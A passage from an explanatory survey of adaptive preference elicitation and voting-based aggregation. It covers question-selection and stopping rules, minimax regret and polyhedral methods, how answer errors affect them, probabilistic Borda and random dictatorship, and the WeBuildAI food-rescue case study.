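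In principle, an analyst could plan the whole sequence of questions, weighing the effort of each against the better decision it might produce. But ten candidates make 45 pairs, so asking about just three different pairs, with two possible answers each, can unfold in 681,120 ways. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) notes that full planning is very difficult to compute and looks one step ahead instead.

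*Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore only the most promising of these paths. The method simulates possible sequences of questions and answers and spends more time on those that have reduced uncertainty the most so far. It models the answers with the Bradley–Terry model and uses an approximation that updates the estimates in under a second. In computational tests, it reduced uncertainty more than simpler rules did within a limited number of questions. However, it is designed to reduce uncertainty about the person's whole utility function, so it can still ask about differences that don't affect the decision.

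### Finding the best alternative and knowing when to stop

Someone who needs to find only the best alternative can skip most of the comparisons among the rest. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) introduces a simple rule for this, called ALEC. After each answer, ALEC re-ranks the alternatives and asks the person to compare the leader with the highest-ranked alternative it hasn't yet been compared with. Once the leader has been compared with every other alternative, ALEC does the same for the one in second place.

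In one random utility model, users say how many times better one alternative is than another. The logarithm of this ratio equals the difference in utility plus normal noise. Under this model, the most informative single question about the difference between two alternatives is a direct comparison of them. For example, if a user has compared Ana with Ben and Ben with Chloe, the estimated difference between Ana and Chloe has twice the variance of a single answer. Asking the user to compare Ana with Chloe once reduces it to two-thirds of the variance of a single answer.

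Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested the rule on simulated users. The table shows how often each method found the best of 15 alternatives. The last four columns are for runs with 30 of the 105 possible comparisons. "Overall precision" chooses questions to minimise the total variance of all the estimates. "Sensitivity" adapts an older method by Harker, in which the user compares the pair whose comparison would affect the estimates most.

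| Standard deviation of noise | All 105 | ALEC | Sensitivity | Overall precision | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 85.5% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 77.5% | 74.2% |
| 0.30 | 76.1% | 68.2% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.50 | 67.5% | 56.0% | 53.4% | 47.9% | 43.8% |

Choosing questions for overall precision worked well for estimating the full ranking but much worse for finding the winner. ALEC and the sensitivity method performed similarly, and neither was ahead at every noise level. With 45 comparisons, ALEC found the winner 85.9%, 75.2% and 65.2% of the time at the three noise levels, almost as often as with all 105 comparisons.

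The analyst also has to decide when to stop asking. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* states that information can be ignored if it costs more than it would improve the decision. One rule is therefore to stop when no question's expected value of information exceeds its cost. But an analyst who looks only one step ahead can stop too soon under this rule, as would happen with Dina at 90%.

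Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, instead stop asking questions when the expected loss from the current recommendation falls below a chosen threshold. At 90% confidence, recommending Ana has an expected loss of 0.14, because Chloe has a 10% chance of being better by 1.39. An analyst with a threshold of 0.1 would therefore ask another question.

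Calvo Pascual and Mazurek use a similar rule based on probability. For each rival, the computer calculates the probability that it is better than the leader by more than a tolerance, such as 5%. The computer stops asking questions when these probabilities add up to at most 10%. The sum can overstate the risk, because several rivals may beat the leader at once, so the rule may stop later than necessary. Without the tolerance, the person might have to answer hundreds of questions to choose between two almost equal alternatives.

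Stopping as soon as the evidence looks good can make ordinary significance tests misleading. If there is no real difference, an analyst who tests normally distributed data at the 5% level on ten evenly spaced occasions, and stops at the first significant result, will still find one about 19% of the time. Bayesian probabilities do not need a correction for this, because they depend on the prior, the noise model and the answers, but not on the analyst's reasons for asking or stopping.

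In simulations with 11 and 15 alternatives, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek combined the rule with a limit of two additional comparisons per alternative. The rule saved 11% to 36% of these additional comparisons, or 8% to 24% of all comparisons. When it ended questioning before the limit, the leader was more than 5% worse than the best alternative in at most 9.5% of cases, just within the 10% target. But when they assumed half as much noise in the prior, this figure rose to more than 17% in the noisiest simulations.

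Part of the benefit may also come from asking fewer questions. When Calvo Pascual and Mazurek compared the rule with asking a fixed number of questions, at least as many as the rule asked on average, the rule found the winner significantly more often in only one of six cases. They have not yet tested the method on real users, who may round their answers, get tired, or become less careful as the questions go on.

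## Elicitation that assumes fixed preferences, and what wrong answers do to it

If Dina has one fixed utility function and always answers according to it, the analyst doesn't need probabilities. After each answer, the analyst rules out every utility function that contradicts it, and the true one always remains. The analyst can stop when all the remaining functions rank the same alternative first, or when the differences between them are too small to matter.

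### Minimising the largest possible loss

Suppose the analyst has narrowed Dina's possible utility functions to three:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function 1 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Utility function 2 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Utility function 3 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Largest regret | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The regret of a recommendation is the utility that Dina loses by not getting her favourite. Recommending Ana has a regret of 7 if the second function is the true one, because Ben is worth 10 and Ana only 3. Minimax regret recommends the alternative whose largest regret is smallest. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of remaining utility functions, this is

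$$\arg\min_j \; \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \; \max_k \,(u_k - u_j).$$

Here it is Chloe, who can never cost Dina more than 4 points.

Minimax regret does not use the probability of each function. If the analyst were 80% sure of the first function and thought the other two equally likely, Ana would have the highest expected utility, 9.1 against Chloe's 7.1, but minimax regret would still select Chloe. That is reasonable if the analyst knows nothing about Dina in advance, but if thousands of similar people have already answered, it wastes the information in their answers. The rule also needs the three functions to be on a common scale. Error-free choices between candidates cannot provide one because they reveal only the order of the utilities. A common solution is to describe the alternatives by attributes and require the attribute weights to add up to one.

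The analyst can next ask Dina to compare the current recommendation with the alternative that causes its largest regret, here "Chloe or Ben?". If Dina chooses Ben, only the second function remains and Ben is certain to be her favourite. If she chooses Chloe, the second function is ruled out and Ana becomes the best recommendation, with a largest regret of 1. One question therefore reduces the largest regret from 4 to at most 1.

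*Group Decision Making with Partial Preferences* (Lu, 2015), supervised by Craig Boutilier, applies this strategy to voting. The unknowns are the missing parts of each voter's ranking, and regret is the number of points by which the chosen candidate could fall short of the true winner. Under the Borda rule, for example, each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below them.

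Suppose all five members of a committee say they prefer Ana to Ben, but nobody has mentioned Chloe. In the worst case for Ana, everyone ranks Chloe first and Ana second, so Chloe wins by five points. Ben and Chloe could each lose by ten, so Ana is the best choice for now, and the analyst asks members to compare her with Chloe. If the first three choose Ana, she leads Chloe by at least one point on each of their ballots and trails by at most one on each of the other two. Ana therefore wins after eight questions, without anyone comparing Ben with Chloe.

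Lu tested the method on the sushi rankings and on 3,662 complete ballots from the 2002 Irish election. The table shows the average number of comparisons per voter needed to be certain of the Borda winner.

| How the analyst chooses questions | Sushi, 10 kinds | Election, 12 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| At random, skipping known answers | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| Most new comparisons revealed | 20.6 | 31.8 |
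| Sorting to get full rankings | 25 | 33 |

Stopping early saves many more comparisons. The regret method needed 5.8 comparisons per voter to reduce the largest possible loss in the election to 18% of its initial value, while the next two methods needed 24 to 26. Finding each question took a few milliseconds.

The answers in these tests came from recorded rankings, so they were never wrong. If one of the three committee members had chosen Ana over Chloe by mistake, Chloe could be one point ahead under the members' true preferences. A mistake by one voter changes only that voter's contribution to the total, but when the analyst is choosing for one person, a single mistake can rule out the right alternative.

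### Cutting the space of weights

When utility is a weighted sum of attributes, each answer rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose Dina gives experience a weight of $w$ and skill a weight of $1-w$. If one candidate is a point ahead of another on experience and a point behind on skill, Dina prefers that candidate when $w$ is above 1/2. If she does, the analyst can next ask about a candidate who is a point ahead on experience and three points behind on skill, whom she prefers when $w$ is above 3/4. Each answer halves the remaining range of weights.

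With more attributes, the possible weights form a many-sided region called a polyhedron, and each answer cuts it along a flat surface. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004) choose cuts that pass near its centre, at right angles to its longest axis. If the region is a rectangle eight units long and one unit wide, a cut across the middle leaves a piece four units long. A lengthwise cut through the middle removes as much area but leaves the most uncertain weight as uncertain as before.

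For a choice between two products, the method works as follows:

1. Find the region's analytic centre, the point whose distances to the sides have the largest product.
2. Approximate the region with an ellipsoid around this centre, and find its longest axis.
3. Take the two points where the axis meets the edge of the region. These represent two people with very different tastes, both consistent with the answers so far.
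4. For each of these people, find the product they would like best, subject to a budget that makes the two products about equally attractive to someone at the centre.

After the last question, the analyst can use the centre as the estimate of the person's weights, or estimate them with hierarchical Bayes, which allows for noise and also uses other people's answers. Toubia and his co-authors tried both in simulations where each person answered 16 questions with four products each. They compared polyhedral questions with random questions, a fixed balanced set, and a set adapted to the average answers in a pretest. The table gives the error in the estimated weights under hierarchical Bayes, as a fraction of the average weight.

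| Noise | Differences between people | Polyhedral | Random | Fixed | Pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Large | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Low | Small | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| High | Large | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| High | Small | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

In the high-noise conditions, a person with average tastes would choose the worse of two products 27% of the time, even if the products differed by the full range of one attribute. Polyhedral questions lost their advantage in these conditions, and when people also had similar tastes, the fixed questions were best. Even with low noise, polyhedral questions reduced the error by only 4% to 6% compared with random ones, but the reduction was 33% when the estimate was the analytic centre, which uses only the person's own answers. Choosing questions well therefore matters most when the analyst has no data beyond those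 answers.

The researchers also used the method to help a business school redesign its executive programmes, with 354 respondents. Each respondent's estimated weights reproduced all 12 of that person's choices, but random answers would have fit just as well, because every possible answer to a polyhedral question leaves part of the region intact. The fit is therefore not evidence that the choices were accurate. The analyst also has no chance to catch a contradiction, because the method never asks a question that earlier answers have already settled.

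It was an open question whether the original method always shrinks the region to a single point. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, prove that a modified version does. It encloses the region in the smallest possible ball and makes several perpendicular cuts through the ball's centre. With two unknown weights, two cuts leave at most a quarter of a disc, which fits in a circle with 71% of the original radius. Each repetition shrinks the radius by at least the same proportion. The guarantee is much weaker when there are many attributes; with ten unknown weights, ten cuts are only guaranteed to reduce the radius by 5%.

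Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, prove a similar result for the utility of money. Suppose Dina's utility rises from 0 at €0 to 1 at €100, each extra euro adds no more than the one before, and no euro adds more than 0.02. The utility of €50 could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, a wider range than for any other amount. The analyst therefore asks whether she would rather have €50 for certain or a 75% chance of €100. If she takes the €50, its utility is at least 0.75, and otherwise it is at most 0.75. Either answer halves the range, and the analyst moves on to whichever amount now has the widest range. Both proofs assume that the utility function stays the same throughout and that every answer is correct.

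### What one wrong answer does

Suppose Dina has a favourite among eight candidates, and the analyst asks whether her favourite is in a particular group of four. The answer leaves four candidates, a second question leaves two, and a third leaves one. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the last candidate is her favourite with probability $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. With 1,024 candidates and ten questions, the probability falls to about 0.35.

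An error rate of 10% is realistic for some decisions. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice choose consistently about 75% to 85% of the time. If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, these rates would imply error rates of 8% to 15%.

A wrong answer also invalidates the guarantee that makes minimax regret attractive. In the table of three utility functions, suppose the second is true but Dina says "Chloe" by mistake when the analyst asks "Chloe or Ben?". The analyst removes the true function and recommends Ana, calculating a maximum loss of 1 when the actual loss is 7. If the analyst then asks "Ana or Chloe?", Dina correctly chooses Chloe. Only the third function remains, so the analyst recommends Chloe and concludes that the loss is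 zero, when it is 4.

With a random utility model, the analyst would have kept the second function as a possibility. If the three functions start out equally likely and the noise is Gumbel with a scale of two points, the second still has a 12% probability after these answers. Later answers could raise that probability again, whereas a deterministic method cannot restore a function it has removed.

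The simplest remedy is to repeat the questions. If the analyst asks each of the three questions about the eight candidates three times and takes the majority answer, each majority answer is right with probability 0.972 and the favourite survives with probability 0.92, but this takes nine questions instead of three. Asking a third time only when the first two answers differ gives the same accuracy with 6.5 questions on average.

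Repeating a question helps only to the extent that the errors are independent. Someone who has misread a résumé may give the same wrong answer three times. If half of all errors persist in this way, the nine questions raise the probability from 0.73 to only 0.84, and if all of them do, repetition doesn't raise it at all.

The constant 10% error rate is also a simplification, because in a random utility model errors are most likely when utilities are close. With standard Gumbel noise, Dina picks the worse candidate 38% of the time when the utility gap is 0.5, 10% when it is 2.2, and 0.7% when it is 5. Her mistakes are therefore concentrated where a wrong choice loses the least utility, but repeating the question is much less effective at correcting them. If she chooses correctly 55% of the time, taking the majority of three answers raises this to only 57%.

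This matters for methods that keep cutting a region near its centre. As the region shrinks, Dina's true weights lie closer to each new cut, so the two options seem increasingly similar to her unless the analyst can offer products that differ more. Her last answers may be little better than guesses. Mistakes at this stage remove only weights that were close to the truth, while a mistake on the first question can remove the whole half of the region that contains it.

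### Allowing for a few mistakes

The analyst can ask overlapping questions instead of repeating the same ones. Six questions can each divide the eight candidates into two groups of four, so that any two candidates are in different groups for at least three of the questions. If Dina makes one mistake, her favourite contradicts one answer and every other candidate contradicts at least two, so the analyst can still identify the favourite. The probability that at most one of the six answers is wrong is 0.89, while the probability that all three of the original answers are right is 0.73.

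Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) apply a similar idea to polyhedral questions. As Wei and colleagues describe it, each past answer has a yes-or-no variable that can "flip" it, and the analyst limits the number of flips. The next question then remains useful even if some past answers are inconsistent. The main difficulty is choosing the limit, since a low one can exclude the person's true preferences and a high one leaves too many possible preferences to consider.

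In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) avoid fixing the number of mistakes in advance. Their computer draws several thousand possible lists of attribute weights at random and counts how many of Dina's answers each list contradicts. It keeps the lists with the fewest contradictions and any with at most two more. The next question compares alternatives that are best under different remaining lists, and the questions stop when the same alternative is best under all of them. A list that was set aside can return if later answers support it.

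The true weights should do well in this count. If another list disagrees with them on ten questions and 10% of answers are wrong, it will average eight more contradictions than the true weights. The chance that it has at most two more is about 1.3%.

Escamocher and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong recommendation approaches zero as the permitted gap in contradictions grows, provided that the sample includes a list that orders the alternatives exactly as Dina does. But for the gap of two used in their experiments, the proof's upper bound on this probability is far above 100%, so only the experiments support using that gap. With 4,000 lists and a 10% error rate, the bound falls below 5% only when the gap reaches 39. The proof also requires every answer to be more likely right than wrong, whatever has happened before, so it does not cover misreadings that persist.

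Other methods assign probabilities to the polyhedron. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, point out that the original method implicitly treats all possible weights as equally likely at the start. They add informative priors and response error. If a cut divides the probability in half and 10% of answers are wrong, the side that contradicts Dina's answer keeps a probability of 10% instead of disappearing. However, keeping every side means that each new cut can divide all the existing pieces, doubling their number.

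*Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Sauré and Vielma, 2019) simplifies this by replacing the pieces with a normal distribution, whose most probable region is an ellipsoid. An answer shifts and narrows the ellipsoid instead of cutting it. The approximation avoids the multidimensional integrals of an exact Bayesian update, which can make searching for the best next question impractical. But a normal distribution has only one peak, so it would fit the weights poorly if the answers pointed to two very different sets of tastes.

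Some methods instead reduce the influence of individual answers. *Robust framework for the joint learning of consumer preferences and market segmentation* (2025) weights past choices differently to deal with inconsistency, and separately allows for people who compare the alternatives inaccurately. *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* uses regularisation, a machine learning technique that makes estimates more stable but fits the data less closely. In simulations and an online experiment with 500 participants, its questions outperformed existing ones in most cases.

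### A direct comparison

Escamocher and colleagues compared their method with minimax regret and with a Bayesian method from Viappiani and Boutilier. Each method had to find a simulated user's favourite among 1,000 alternatives when 10% of the user's answers were wrong. The ranges cover problems with three to six attributes, with 100 simulated users for each.

| Method | Questions | Seconds per question | Found the favourite |
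|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 5–17 | 3.4–4.1 | 28–60% |
| Bayesian | 12–36 | 2.6–5.5 | 97–100% |
| Counting contradictions, fast version | 11–36 | 0.04 | 97–100% |
| Counting contradictions, even splits | 12–28 | 0.3–4.8 | 99–100% |

The fast version of the new method asks about the alternatives that are best under the most surviving lists, while the other version looks for the question that divides the lists most evenly. The fast version needs about 16 seconds of preparation for each catalogue, but it can reuse the results for every user.

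Minimax regret asked about half as many questions as the other methods, and it failed roughly as often as the simple error calculation predicts. With three attributes it asked 4.6 questions on average. The probability of answering that many without a mistake is 62%, and the method found the favourite 60% of the time. With six attributes it asked 16.7 questions, and the probability falls to 17%. The method found the favourite 28% of the time, which is higher presumably because some mistakes did no harm.

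The Bayesian method and the new one perform too similarly for a test with 100 users per setting to show which is more accurate. The difference in speed is much clearer. With 10,000 lists and four attributes, the fast version still found the favourite every time at an error rate of 15%, but its accuracy fell to 94% at 20% and 88% at 25%.

These results probably overstate how easy it is to find the exact favourite. With 1,000 alternatives, many must be nearly tied, yet the simulated users compared near-ties as reliably as obvious pairs. Under a random utility model, answers to the last few questions would be much noisier, and no method could reliably separate the top alternatives in 36 questions. But the test also counts a close second as a complete failure, although the user would hardly notice the difference. Average loss in utility would be a better measure for both reasons.

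If all of Dina's answers are right, minimax regret limits her loss under every utility function that fits them, and it needs no prior. The Bayesian method in this comparison stopped when the *expected* loss fell below 0.001. The expected loss allows for wrong answers, but it depends on the prior and the noise model. An analyst can combine the two approaches by applying minimax regret only to the utility functions that contradict few of Dina's answers. Escamocher and colleagues note that their stopping rule already does this, since it requires the largest regret over the surviving lists to be zero. They suggest allowing a small regret instead, which might save questions.

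### When the noise model is wrong

An analyst who allows for wrong answers still has to decide what error rate to assume. Suppose the analyst wants to know only whether Dina prefers Ana or Ben, starts by considering both equally likely, and repeats the question until one answer is at least 95% likely to be correct. One candidate must then lead by two answers if the analyst assumes that 10% of answers are wrong, and by four if the analyst assumes 30%. The table shows the average number of questions and how often the conclusion is right, assuming independent errors.

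| Analyst's assumption | No answers wrong | 10% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 question, 100% | 1 question, 90% | 1 question, 70% |
| 10% errors | 2 questions, 100% | 2.4 questions, 99% | 3.4 questions, 84% |
| 30% errors | 4 questions, 100% | 5 questions, over 99.9% | 9.3 questions, 97% |

Assuming too much noise leads to unnecessary questions, while assuming too little leads to overconfidence. An analyst who assumes a 10% error rate reports a probability of 99% when the lead reaches two, but if the true rate is 30%, that conclusion is right only 84% of the time. Underestimating the error rate is still more accurate than ignoring errors.

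Chen and Liu estimate the size of the Gumbel noise from the answers, along with the utility function. To make this possible, they fix the scale by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. They also require the utility function to be increasing and concave. The maximum likelihood problem then becomes a convex program, which a computer can solve without getting stuck at a lower local maximum. They prove bounds on the estimation error for a given number of answers, under suitable conditions on the lotteries. Estimating the noise requires questions that overlap enough for answers to conflict. In the polyhedral questionnaires, no answer can conflict with the others, so one person's answers cannot be used to estimate how noisy they are.

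These results assume that Gumbel noise is the right model, and the shape of the noise determines how much a careless slip affects the estimate. Suppose Dina clicks on the wrong name when one candidate is five points better than the other. With standard Gumbel noise, this answer has a probability of 0.7%, so it counts as strong evidence that the gap is smaller than the analyst thought, or even reversed. Counting contradictions limits the slip's influence, but gives it the same weight as a wrong guess between near-equals. An analyst can allow for both kinds of mistake by assuming that a small share of answers, such as 2%, are random clicks and that the rest follow the random utility model. The probability of Dina's answer then rises to 1.7%, so her slip has less influence on the estimate.

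## Combining individual models into a group choice

Once an analyst has a separate model for each member of a committee, the analyst can use the models to predict how each member would rank the candidates. A voting rule then combines these predicted rankings in place of the members' own votes.

Two common rules give points for places in a ranking. Plurality gives one point to the first choice on each ballot only. Borda gives each candidate one point for every candidate ranked below them on a ballot. Suppose three members submit the rankings Ana, Ben, Chloe; Ana, Chloe, Ben; and Ben, Ana, Chloe. Ana, Ben and Chloe then score 2, 1 and 0 under plurality, and 5, 3 and 1 under Borda.

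Normally the candidate with the highest score wins, but under a randomised voting rule each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to their score. Under probabilistic plurality, Ana wins with probability 2/3 and Ben with probability 1/3. Under probabilistic Borda, the probabilities are 5/9 for Ana, 3/9 for Ben and 1/9 for the third candidate.

### Expected scores

If a member's ranking is random, so are the points it gives. Ana's expected plurality score from a member is the probability that the member ranks her first. Her Borda score counts the rivals ranked below her, so its expected value is the sum of her probabilities of beating each rival. For member $i$ and alternative $j$, this is

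$$E[\text{Borda}_{ij}] = \sum_{k \ne j} P_i(j \succ k).$$

Both are easy to calculate under the Plackett–Luce model. With normal noise, Borda is easier than plurality, because it needs only pairwise probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues prove that under a randomised voting rule, an alternative's probability of winning is proportional to its total expected score. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that member $i$ gives to alternative $j$, and $M$ is the total number of points that all the members give out, then

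$$P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i E[s_{ij}].$$

Without this result, an analyst would have to average over every possible combination of rankings, and five members ranking ten candidates can produce about $6 \times 10^{32}$ of them.

The proof starts from the probability that $j$ wins for a given set of rankings, which is $j$'s score divided by $M$. If $M$ is the same for every set of rankings, the average of this probability is $j$'s expected score divided by $M$. If the group's score is also the sum of separate scores from each member, its expected value is the sum of their expected values. Zhao and colleagues assume that members' rankings are independent, but the proof works without this assumption because expected values add up even when the scores are correlated.

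Positional scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking, meet both conditions. Plurality always gives out one point per member, and Borda with ten candidates always gives out 45. But Zhao and colleagues state the theorem for voting rules in general. Their list of rules with randomised versions also includes approval voting, range voting and Copeland's rule, which can break one of the conditions.

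Under approval voting, members approve as many candidates as they like, so the total number of approvals can vary. Suppose a single member approves only Ana half the time, and both Ben and Chloe the other half. Each candidate has an expected score of 1/2, so the theorem would give each a 1/3 probability of winning. But Ana wins half the time, and Ben and Chloe each win a quarter of the time. Range voting, in which members rate each candidate, has the same problem unless every member's ratings must add up to the same total.

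Copeland's rule gives a candidate one point for each rival they beat by majority vote and half a point for each tie. The total across candidates is always the same, but a candidate's score is not the sum of separate scores from each member, because a majority depends on everyone's ballots at once. Suppose three members each independently prefer Ana to Ben with probability 2/3. Ana wins the majority vote with probability 20/27, or 74%, while adding up the individual scores would give her 67% of the points.

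The same example shows that the theorem's probabilities do not predict the outcome of an ordinary election. If 10,001 independent voters each choose Ana over Ben with probability 51%, she wins a majority vote about 98% of the time, but a plurality lottery only 51% of the time.

### Two people with opposite tastes

Suppose Dina's Plackett–Luce weights for Ana, Ben and Chloe are 4, 2 and 1, and Emil's are 1, 2 and 4.

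| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that Dina ranks the candidate first | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Probability that Emil ranks the candidate first | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |
| **Probabilistic plurality** | **5/14** | **4/14** | **5/14** |
| Expected Borda score from Dina | 22/15 | 1 | 8/15 |
| Expected Borda score from Emil | 8/15 | 1 | 22/15 |
| **Probabilistic Borda** | **1/3** | **1/3** | **1/3** |

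Ana's expected Borda score from Dina, for example, is 2/3 for beating Ben plus 4/5 for beating Chloe, which makes 22/15.

Ben does worse under plurality because it ignores second places. If Dina and Emil had stronger opinions, with weights of 100, 10 and 1 for Dina and 1, 10 and 100 for Emil, Ben's chance under plurality would fall from 29% to 9%. Under Borda it would stay at one third, because rarely coming last would offset rarely coming first.

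Expected scores also depend on how consistently people choose. Suppose three members of a committee each choose Ana over Ben 55% of the time, while two others choose Ben 95% of the time. If each member casts one vote for whichever candidate they choose more often, Ana wins by three votes to two. But her expected score is 1.75, against 3.25 for Ben. Members whose answers are less noisy get more influence, whether or not they care more about the result, as also happens when a committee adds up fitted utilities.

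*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) shows how much total utility a large group can lose by choosing the candidate with the highest Borda score. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone follows the Plackett–Luce model with utilities multiplied by the same number $\beta$, which is larger when choices are less noisy. The total utility of the best candidate is then at most

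$$\beta\,\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

times that of the Borda winner. This is about 2.2 when $\beta$ is 1 and 5.1 when it is 5. The guarantee is weaker when there is less noise, because nearly noiseless votes reveal the order of people's utilities but little about their size.

### Letting chance pick the winner

Probabilistic plurality is also known as random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to drawing one ballot at random and selecting its first choice. A committee willing to decide this way needs a model only to predict the probability of each outcome. To make the choice, it can draw a member at random and ask for that member's favourite, which gives the same probabilities with a single question.

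The main argument for random dictatorship is that nobody can gain by lying. A member's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome, so members do best by naming their true favourite. The rule also gives every member an equal chance of deciding, so a minority of 20% gets its way 20% of the time instead of never.

Few other rules give people no reason to lie. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) proved that any such rule based on rankings is a lottery over two kinds of procedure: those that let only one voter affect the result, and those that restrict the result to a fixed pair of alternatives. If there are at least three alternatives and the rule must also never choose one when everyone prefers the same other alternative, only random dictatorships remain, possibly with unequal chances for different voters.

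Gibbard called such lotteries "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". One defect is that random dictatorship cannot pick a compromise candidate, as Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. Suppose Dina's utilities for Ana, Ben and Chloe are 10, 0 and 9, and Emil's are 0, 10 and 9. Drawing Dina's or Emil's name from the hat gives the job to Ana or Ben, so Dina and Emil each have an expected utility of 5, whereas choosing Chloe would give them both 9.

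Probabilistic Borda gives Chloe a chance and gives members no reason to lie. It is equivalent to drawing two candidates and one member at random and appointing whichever candidate the member prefers. A member who misreports their preference between the two can only get the candidate they like less. The randomised version of Copeland's rule works the same way, except that the whole group votes on the pair.

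However, these lotteries often choose candidates whom nobody wants. If every member ranks the same ten candidates in the same order, probabilistic Borda appoints their unanimous favourite only 20% of the time. With $m$ candidates, it never gives any candidate a chance above $2/m$. Brandt and colleagues prove that, with at least three candidates and three voters, no rule that prevents voters from gaining by lying can guarantee more than $2/m$ to a candidate who beats every other by majority vote.

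The impossibility depends on allowing every possible set of rankings. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, 2023) shows that if the number of voters is odd and some candidate is certain to beat each of the others by majority vote, a group can always choose that candidate without giving anyone a reason to lie. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) shows that random dictatorship cannot keep its good properties when voters may rank alternatives as equal, although this problem doesn't arise when the noise has a continuous distribution.

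Zhao and colleagues prefer randomised rules partly because the probabilities show how good each alternative is. For example, they say an alternative that wins with probability 0.8 can be seen as much better than the rest. But under probabilistic Borda with three or more alternatives, even a unanimous favourite cannot reach 0.8. Treating the probabilities as scores is safer, and a committee that doesn't need a lottery can appoint the candidate with the highest score. However, the committee then loses the lottery's protection against lying, since a member can help a favoured candidate by ranking that candidate's strongest rival last.

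### Voting on where to send food

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, used individual models and Borda to design a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from businesses such as grocery shops to organisations such as food pantries. On a busy day, its staff had to match more than 100 donations to recipients, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Sending food to the neediest organisations could mean longer drives, so the researchers asked the people involved how to balance need against driving distance.

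The study began with three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, counting a couple who took part together as one volunteer. Each participant answered 40 to 50 randomly generated questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. For each recipient, participants saw the travel time, the donation type, the number of people served, the neighbourhood's income, poverty and food access, and how recently and how often the recipient had received food. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their models.

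Lee and colleagues fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's answers, with mean utility as a weighted sum of these attributes. "Utility" here means what the person considers the benefit to society, not the benefit to the person. The Thurstone–Mosteller model predicted answers better than Plackett–Luce. Adding squared terms let the model represent people who favoured medium-sized organisations, but made predictions slightly worse overall, probably because there were too few answers to estimate the extra weights.

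Participants could also write their own scoring rules, giving points for each attribute. Fourteen of them then answered 50 new questions to test the fitted models and the written rules. The models predicted 83% of these answers on average (56% to 94% across participants), and the rules predicted 78% (68% to 92%). *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had earlier reported about 90% for the fitted models. Some errors are unavoidable if people's answers are random, but the researchers did not report how often participants gave the same answer when asked the same question again, which would have shown how much the predictions could improve.

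Of the 15 participants who completed every stage, ten chose the fitted model to represent them and five chose their written rule. One of the five chose his rule even though it had predicted only 76% of his answers and the fitted model had predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. A staff member noticed that the comparisons made her think about daily concerns such as travel time, while writing rules made her focus on income and poverty. Her priorities depended on how the researchers asked, which is a larger problem than noise around one set of priorities.

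For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. A staff member then chooses from the top twelve. Nearly all participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they suggested giving staff 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. With only three staff members, each staff vote counts about as much as five recipients' votes.

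The system uses less information than the models provide because it takes only a single ranking from each one. A recipient barely ahead of another therefore gets the same extra point as one far ahead. Expected Borda scores would split that point almost evenly between two nearly tied recipients.

The researchers ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its first choices with where the staff had actually sent the food.

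| | Staff | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | 5% | 20% |
| Gini index of inequality (0 is equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system spread donations more evenly and sent them to poorer areas without lengthening trips. But these results come from a simulation that included only some of the constraints staff face. The simulation also did not compare Borda with other ways of combining the models, or with a single participant's model, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from voting. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32.

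Lee and colleagues think it is virtually impossible for participants to gain from dishonest answers, because each model affects many decisions that nobody can predict. That may be too optimistic, since a large food pantry in a poor area could exaggerate the importance of size and poverty, which would help it with almost every donation.

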